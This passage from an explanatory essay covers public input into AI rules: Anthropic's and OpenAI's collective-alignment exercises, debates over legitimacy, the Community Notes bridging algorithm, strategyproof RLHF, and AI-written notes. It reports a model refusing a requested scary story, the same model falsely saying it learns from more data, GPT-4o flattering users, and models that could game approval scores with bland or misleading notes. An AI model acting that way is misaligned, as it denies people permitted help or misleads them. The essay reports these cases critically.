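The experiment didn't measure how reliably the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, noted that nobody had yet studied this for individual principles. Huang and colleagues give examples in which the model seemed to follow its principles, though some are not encouraging.

One of the public's principles is "Choose the response that is least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused, while a model trained the same way on Anthropic's constitution told one. Most people who voted for that rule probably meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten its users, not that it should refuse to tell scary stories on request. Another principle favours answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When someone asked whether it could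 learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to get smarter with more data. The other model answered that its knowledge was fixed by its training. The public model's answer fits the rule but is probably misleading.

Participants voted on rules without seeing what those rules would do. It is easy to agree that a chatbot should be as helpful or fair as possible, which may partly explain why the two groups agreed so much. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour in future, and letting them discuss the rules before they vote.

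### OpenAI's survey of August 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey that asked people about examples without showing them the rules. The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. A third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. Each person considered 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer.

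Participants ranked the answers by their own preference, so the survey was closer to ordinary annotation than to Rousseau's question about what serves everyone. It differed from ordinary annotation mainly because participants also wrote explanations, which can show whether someone rejected an answer as false or found it dull.

OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec by having an AI model apply the Spec to rank the same answers. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

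The 80% doesn't quite show that the public agreed with the Spec. The Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, and OpenAI says its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content but didn't accept proposals to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences or to allow erotica.

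OpenAI's reasons concern effects that participants hadn't considered. A tailored political message may look harmless to someone judging a single request, but a campaign could use the same permission to manipulate millions of people. Participants had also judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These are good reasons not to follow the survey automatically. The person rating the advice about the quarrel similarly left out its effect on the sister.

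OpenAI's refusal on erotica didn't last long. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce it for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The announcement matched what survey participants had wanted, but the survey may not have caused it.

OpenAI didn't ask participants whether they approved of the final amendments. It admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that it could only find out by asking them. A better exercise would probably combine the two companies' methods by showing people a draft rule with the answers it produces and letting them revise the rule.

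### Did later rules use public input?

Both companies have since used public input, but only as advice. Before the August survey, OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes to the February 2025 edition. It later said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was investing in this kind of public feedback.

Anthropic's website had told participants that the company would use their rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The researchers trained a model on those rules, but for research. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to its own constitution. The exercise therefore influenced a widely used product, but only slightly, given that the public's text contained 75 principles.

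### What the public can check

Written rules show the public more about why a model behaves as it does than ratings do. The scary-story refusal looks strange on its own, but anyone who reads the public constitution can find the principle that probably caused it and argue for a better one. Nobody can do this with thousands of annotators' choices, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes the same comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* that a published specification lets people tell whether a bad answer was intended or a mistake. He thinks this is useful even if the rules are poor.

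Neither exercise limits the company's power much. The company or its partners chose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to word the result. When OpenAI rejected an amendment, it gave reasons, as Swiss councils must when they reject a citizenship application. OpenAI's participants could complain, but they could not appeal to a court as rejected applicants in Switzerland can.

### Does public input make the rules legitimate?

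The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025) argue that people who disagree with a chatbot on a controversial moral question have no good reason to accept its answer, whether its developers used crowdsourced judgments, RLHF or Constitutional AI. They think these methods provide neither good evidence that the answer is right nor a political reason to accept it. Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse who opposes assisted dying that the practice is morally acceptable, because a sample of the public supported a rule that implies this. The sample's opinion doesn't show that she is wrong, so the sample doesn't fill the role of evidence that Coyne describes for annotators. It doesn't fill his role of authority either, because she took no part in the vote and no law or agreement binds her to its result.

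Steingrüber and Baum reply in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that this confuses two problems. Constitutional AI and RLHF are techniques for putting values into a model, and they leave open who chooses the values. A panel of philosophers could write a constitution, or everyone affected could vote on one. This reply defends Constitutional AI as a technique. But Collective Constitutional AI is also a procedure for choosing values, so Schuster and Kilov's challenge still applies to it, because a vote among 1,002 screened Americans has little authority over people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Kenya.

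Steingrüber and Baum are cautious about the case for democratic rules. If we knew which values were correct, we could justify a rule by showing that it was correct. Since we don't, supporters of democracy hope to justify it by giving everyone affected a say. One argument is that the public will choose better rules than experts, perhaps for the reasons given by Condorcet's jury theorem. But this assumes that questions about values have correct answers, which the people who make the argument often doubt. A panel of experts could also appeal to the theorem.

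The other argument is that a company coerces its users if it imposes values they reject. Steingrüber and Baum think this depends on whether users can go elsewhere. An assistant that refuses to order meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, but it would coerce people if nearly all shopping went through it. They therefore suggest preventing monopolies and making sure that people can choose among systems with different values. This would help users more than people affected by how others use these systems. For example, switching chatbots wouldn't help a tenant whose landlord used one to write her a threatening letter.

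Steingrüber and Baum also warn that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a minimum that is too vague to guide a system. The public constitution has this problem, with principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable", and it leaves out the dispute between liberty and the common good. Somebody has to make such rules more specific, and if the company does so alone, the public hasn't approved what it adds.

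A vote first needs its own rules about who takes part and how to count the votes, and people can reasonably reject those rules too. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two.

### A floor that preferences can't change

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan object to the whole aim of following aggregated preferences. They argue that a fair procedure can still produce bad rules, because majorities have often supported discrimination, and that many common preferences help keep societies poor or unjust. In a 2019 survey they cite, 54% of Lebanese citizens had used personal connections to get public services. Using connections may be sensible for each person when officials are corrupt, but a chatbot that helped everyone do it would entrench the corruption. As with the farmers in Buchanan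 and Tullock's township, each person would gain by doing it, but they would all be worse off if everyone did.

One proposal is to set a fixed minimum: a system should solve the user's actual problem while being accurate and honest and respecting the rule of law. Developers could check these requirements against something other than approval, such as whether a forecast came true. Once it meets this minimum, a chatbot could adapt to different values, for example by giving more weight to family duties when it advises someone who cares about them.

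One objection is that the floor reflects a particular Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition but reply that a claim's truth doesn't depend on how many people believe it. This reply works well for accuracy but less well for some of the moral questions they raise. For instance, they object to a chatbot that endorses hitting children, but also report that parents may legally hit their children in more than 130 jurisdictions. The floor would require the chatbot to report the evidence of harm, but it is less clear that the chatbot would have to condemn the practice.

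The Anthropic experiment partly supports Kazeev and Phan. Americans who voted on rules for the public constitution chose many of the minimum standards the two propose, including that answers be "as truthful as possible" and "as law abiding as possible", and that they admit to flaws. People who rate individual answers, however, sometimes reward flattery. This fits Kazeev and Phan's claim that people aspire to something better than they reward in the moment, but it also suggests that their complaint applies more to ratings than to asking the public about rules. They would themselves publish the minimum standards with reasons and let affected communities challenge them.

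### Control at every stage

The public might want to decide more than the rules for a chatbot's answers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose "collective control", in which the public would have input at each stage of development. This would include whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, and then the choice of data, labels, type of model and what training rewards. In these exercises, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asked participants whether a system should be built.

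Most people don't have a view about model types, but they may care about energy use or whether a system can explain its decisions, and both depend on the type. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that organisations with technical expertise could represent them. Their paper offers a way to analyse such decisions with voting theory, but doesn't design or test institutions. They also want the weight of each group's preferences to be decided democratically, perhaps by a council with expert advisers. Somebody would still have to appoint the council, so the problem of where to begin remains.

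### Setting limits by collective consent

A chatbot often needs a set of acceptable answers rather than a single best one. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose such a set. Each person says how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. A rule then determines which options have society's consent, which may be all, some or none of them. Somebody else chooses among the options that remain.

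Three possible reasons to withhold consent from an option are that too few people accept it, that it burdens a minority disproportionately, or that a clearly better option is available. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as requiring 60% of people to accept the option. Thresholds are provably the only rules that judge each option independently of the others and meet some basic conditions, such as treating everybody alike. But a threshold can't distinguish scattered, mild objections from a minority's strong, united objection.

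To protect minorities, they adapt an idea by the economist Hervé Moulin that gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with a share s of the population can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than a fraction 1 − s of the options to it. Suppose 1,000 people, 50 of them blind, consider 40 possible rules for a chatbot. The blind participants make up 5% of the group, so to block a rule they must all prefer more than 95% of the rules to it. If they all find the rule about pictures unacceptable and rank it last, they prefer the other 39 rules, or 97.5%, to it, and can block it even if the other 950 people want it.

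Unlike the consensus score, this method doesn't need software to find the group beforehand, because any people who share a strong enough objection can form one. Like other vetoes, it could also block a rule that helps nearly everyone. Dong and colleagues therefore prefer a version in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. This would make it harder for the 50 blind participants to stop a rule that 950 people support, weakening the protection the veto was meant to provide.

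The result also depends on which rules are on the list. If the company adds two absurd rules that the blind participants like even less than the one about pictures, those participants prefer only 39 of the 42 rules to it, or 93%, so they lose their veto even though nobody has changed their mind about the original 40.

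## Community Notes and the requirement that opposed groups agree

Community Notes is the fact-checking system on the social network X, where millions of people read posts. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page describes a similar rule for its own platforms.

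Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. At first it recommended a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. This threshold was much higher than a simple majority, but a group that supplied 84% of a note's ratings could still get it recommended without anyone else's support. In February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with the algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*.

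### How the score separates helpfulness from viewpoint

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's helpfulness score. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, the product of the two numbers is positive and raises the prediction. The software estimates these positions by finding the values that best predict past ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

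X shows a note if its score, i_n, is at least 0.40 and labels it not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or less. Notes with scores in between need more ratings, and only contributors can see them, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety are on the blue side (f_u = 1) and ten on the green side (f_u = −1), μ is 0.3, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict.

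| | Blue raters who approve | Green raters who approve | Overall approval | Viewpoint (f_n) | Helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.6 |
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The old rule would have passed both notes. Under the new rule, the one-sided note gets a helpfulness of 0.2, the only value that fits both sides' ratings. The formula then gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for blue raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for green raters. In effect, the ten green raters count as much as the ninety blue ones.

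The real calculation also discourages large values. For each rating, the software minimises the squared error of the prediction plus two penalties:

0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

With these penalties, and the raters' positions and μ held fixed, the two notes score 0.43 and 0.17, so X would show only the broad one. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, which matters most when only one side has rated a note. If 100 blue raters all approved a note and no green rater had seen it, we couldn't tell from the ratings whether they approved because the note was good or because it fit their viewpoint. The software would attribute most of the approval to viewpoint and give the note a helpfulness of only 0.11.

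The rule doesn't strictly require each side to approve. When equal numbers of blue and green raters judge a note, its score depends only on their overall approval, which must reach 76% in this example. If every blue rater likes a note, 52% of the green raters must like it too. The score for the public's statements in Anthropic's experiment penalizes uneven support more, because it multiplies the two groups' approval.

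*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, compares finding such a note to finding a Condorcet winner. That comparison is misleading because the one-line answer about the fern was a Condorcet winner even though 45 of the 100 annotators ranked it last.

### Effects on belief, sharing and trust

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the algorithm on Twitter users. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes the algorithm chose were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the 84% rule, the figure was 22%, the same as for all the tested notes. Both parties also found the algorithm's notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

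The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, and the top score in such a comparison tends to be slightly inflated by chance. In a second survey, with new notes, the reduction was 26%. In a live test, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

Later evidence on sharing is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews two 2024 analyses by Chuai and co-authors. The earlier one found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and the more recent one found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

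The delay before notes appear may explain part of the disagreement. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its displayed note, while reposts have a half-life of about 6 hours. If reposting declined steadily at that rate, about 95% of it would be over after 26 hours. A note that then prevented 61% of the remaining reposts would prevent only 3% of the total. Some notes appear much sooner than the average, so this calculation understates the effect of the earliest ones. Still, a study of what happens after notes appear could find a large effect while a study of misinformation across the whole site found almost none.

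The evidence on trust is more encouraging. The same review describes a 2024 experiment by Drolsbach and co-authors in which people who saw notes were better at identifying misleading posts. They also trusted the notes more than plain warnings such as "Checked by fact-checkers", whatever their politics. But the plain warnings gave no explanation, so people may have trusted the notes because they included one, rather than because both sides had approved them.

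### Did the rule change the raters?

Under the old rule, contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own side and reject their opponents' notes. Bertani and colleagues examined whether this changed when the algorithm did, using data on 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from July 2021 to September 2022. After the change, contributors' estimated viewpoints were less sharply split into two camps. A measure of how neatly their ratings of one another divided them into opposing groups also fell, from 0.74 to 0.65. The pattern held among people who contributed both before and after the change, so newcomers don't fully explain it.

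However, the share of negative interactions among contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this could come from how people earn the right to write notes. They have to give ratings that match the eventual consensus, and it is easier to spot one flaw in a bad note than to check every source in a good one.

Ten independent evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored 28.8 on average and the earlier ones 15.5, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. The study also can't prove that the rule caused any of these changes, because Twitter was changing in other ways at the same time.

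### True notes that one side rejects

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that X displays around 10% of notes and that this share is declining. By another measure, which Bertani and colleagues cite, about 13% of posts with at least one proposed note have one on display. Some notes are rightly withheld because they are wrong, badly written or unnecessary. More worryingly, 30.2% of the notes that first qualify for display later disappear, especially on high-stakes topics.

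The rule measures whether a note appeals to both sides, which is only indirect evidence that the note is true. Suppose a post says that a senator opposed a bill, and a note links to the official record showing that he supported it. Equal numbers of blue and green raters rate the note, and 95% of the blue raters and 20% of the green raters call it helpful. Approval is then 57.5% and the score is 0.24, so X leaves the false post uncorrected, even though anyone could check the record.

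*Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how volunteers in different languages depend on professional fact-checkers, warns that such algorithms favour topics on which users can agree and may neglect claims that are contentious but verifiably true or false. It also cites evidence that, at least in some fields, the notes X displays tend to be accurate. The rule therefore seems better at keeping bad notes out than at letting good ones through. Wojcik and colleagues chose this balance deliberately because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one. They acknowledged that in an extreme case the system might work well only on trivial topics, though they had seen it produce good notes on politics and health.

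*Two Fault Lines* (2026), which uses newer data, reports that notes about scams and cryptocurrency fraud easily win support from both sides. Words such as "giveaway" and "airdrop" are typical of displayed notes with broad appeal, while terms from Serbian and French politics are typical of displayed notes that lean to one side. Notes also tend to match their writers' leanings, with 71% falling on the writer's own side, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

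A minority can block a note, much as it could under the two-thirds rule in the example of farmers and creditors. If a tenth of the raters are green and all of them reject a note, they can keep it off the site. This protects them from a hostile majority that wants to attach its opinions to their posts. But it also lets them block corrections of their own false claims, and blocking isn't neutral when the misleading post stays up without a note.

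### Divisions the data don't reveal

The original algorithm describes each person's viewpoint with a single number. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it barely improved the predictions and made them harder to interpret. They expected to add more numbers as the number of contributors grew. *Two Fault Lines* finds a second line of division in the much larger data now available.

The rule can turn back into a majority vote when the algorithm doesn't measure the division that matters for a note. Suppose 90 city dwellers approve a note about farming and ten farmers reject it, while the algorithm's single number measures only left and right. If each group is half left-wing and half right-wing, left and right approve the note at the same rate. The algorithm therefore gives the note a score of 0.52, and X shows it even though every farmer rejected it.

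In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note that methods like this lack formal guarantees. They prefer the proportional veto from the example of the blind participants because it works even for groups that software hasn't detected. Their main application is AI-written statements, such as those of the Habermas machine, which drafts a common position for a group of people. Because a language model can write an unlimited number of statements, they measure a group's veto by the share of the model's likely output that its members prefer. Suppose a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. If that minority makes up 5% of the population, it can block the insults because it prefers the other 99% of the output.

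This would protect the farmers better, but it solves a somewhat different problem. Chooi and colleagues consider a group that must choose a common statement, and they prove that some option always survives the vetoes under a slightly relaxed condition. X doesn't have to show any note, and a veto doesn't help it decide whether a disputed note is true.

### When raters don't rate honestly

A coordinated group can change a simple average by adding ratings. If 60 of 100 honest raters like a note, it fails the 84% rule, but 150 coordinated approvals would raise it to 84%.

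Under the newer rule, a group gains much less from numbers alone. The software places people who always rate alike close together on the viewpoint scale, so it attributes their shared enthusiasm for a note mainly to their shared viewpoint. Rousseau wanted something close to this when he complained that a faction supplies only one opinion. The software also drops raters who agreed with notes' provisional results less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removed about half of all raters and ratings in the 2022 data. The filter excludes careless and malicious raters, but it can also exclude people who were right when most others were wrong.

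Twitter counted only early ratings and delayed publishing the data by 48 hours to stop raters from passing this test by copying others. X still publishes the algorithm, the notes and the ratings, as a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) points out. This lets outsiders look for manipulation.

The system is still vulnerable to dishonest ratings. In a simple majority vote between two options, a voter has no reason to lie, because voting against the option she prefers can only hurt it. With Community Notes, each rating also affects how the software interprets the rater's other ratings. Someone who wants to qualify to write notes has a reason to predict the consensus instead of giving her own judgment. If she does, her rating is no longer independent evidence about the note.

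### The price of making honesty the best strategy

Annotators who train AI systems may also have a reason to misreport what they prefer. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result she likes better by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that the existing method MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to help the worst-off group, is not strategyproof, and neither is another existing method that aims for the highest average welfare. They prove that a single dishonest annotator can make the second method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

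They then prove that a strategyproof method, one that resists all dishonesty, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators. For a group of 40, the size of InstructGPT's, that is one fortieth.

The proof relies on a voting theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. Roughly, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. Suppose it follows one of the 40 annotators, whose favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else. Another answer is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to the other 39. The rule picks her favourite, so average welfare is 0.025, when the other answer would have made it almost 1. A rule limited to two fixed options does just as badly when both are bad.

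A method can do better if people's preferences have a simple enough structure. Suppose five annotators want answers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 sentences. If the developers use the average, the answer has four sentences, but the last annotator can get the ten she wants by claiming to want 40. If they use the median, the answer has three sentences, and exaggerating doesn't help her.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to reward models that score answers by a weighted sum of features. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. An annotator can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. This works only if developers can adjust every feature independently, and in practice making an answer more thorough usually makes it longer.

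The method's welfare guarantee also requires the median to approach the average as the number of annotators grows. This condition fails when a minority has much more at stake. In the vote on the lift where each top-floor household loses 300 francs, the median household gains 100 francs while the average household loses 20. A median rule would close the lift, because it limits the effect of exaggeration partly by discarding real differences in how much people care.

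### Training AI systems on cross-group approval

An ordinary reward model gives every annotator's choice equal weight, so its Borda ranking can still favour whatever the largest group likes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose training note-writing models on cross-group approval instead (*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*).

Li and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would combine these predictions into the note's expected helpfulness score, i_n, and train the language model to write notes that score well. AI systems and people would both write notes, but only people would rate them. They argue that the public's trust depends on who judges the notes rather than who drafts them.

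X put part of this plan into practice quickly. On 1 July 2025 it announced a pilot in which outside developers' AI systems can propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Developers don't have to train a model on predicted approval to take part, although the public ratings make that possible. In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to score them. AI writers can draft notes faster, but they can't make opposed raters agree any sooner, and a large increase in drafts could leave each one waiting longer for ratings.

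A model trained this way may learn to please all sides without informing them. Li and colleagues warn that notes could converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. For example, a post might claim that a new drug cures a disease. One note says that the only trial found no benefit, and 90% of blue raters and 55% of green raters approve of it. Another says that research continues and readers should consult several sources, and 80% of each side approve. The second note has the higher average, 80% against 72.5%, and only it would clear the 76% mark, so a model trained on these scores would learn to leave out the trial's result.

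*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) provides some evidence against this worry. It examines four sets of statements from Polis, the website that Anthropic used for its public constitution. Vague statements were no better at winning support from both opinion groups, and vagueness could also reduce enthusiasm among people who already agreed. But people wrote those statements to express their views. A model that gets thousands of attempts to raise its score may find kinds of vagueness that work better.

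Li and colleagues suggest rewarding notes for new styles and approaches as well as for high predicted scores. That might make notes less bland, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. They also warn that a model could learn to write persuasive notes with impressive but misleading evidence. Requiring approval from both sides would stop the model from simply flattering one side, as GPT-4o flattered individual users, but it wouldn't protect against a falsehood that both sides find plausible.

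To help raters catch such errors, Li and colleagues propose having one AI system attack a note's sources and reasoning while another defends them. A rater who would never have opened the cited study could then learn that it doesn't support the note. This works only if the critic finds the flaw and the rater recognises it, and a persuasive defence could also lead her to drop a correct objection.
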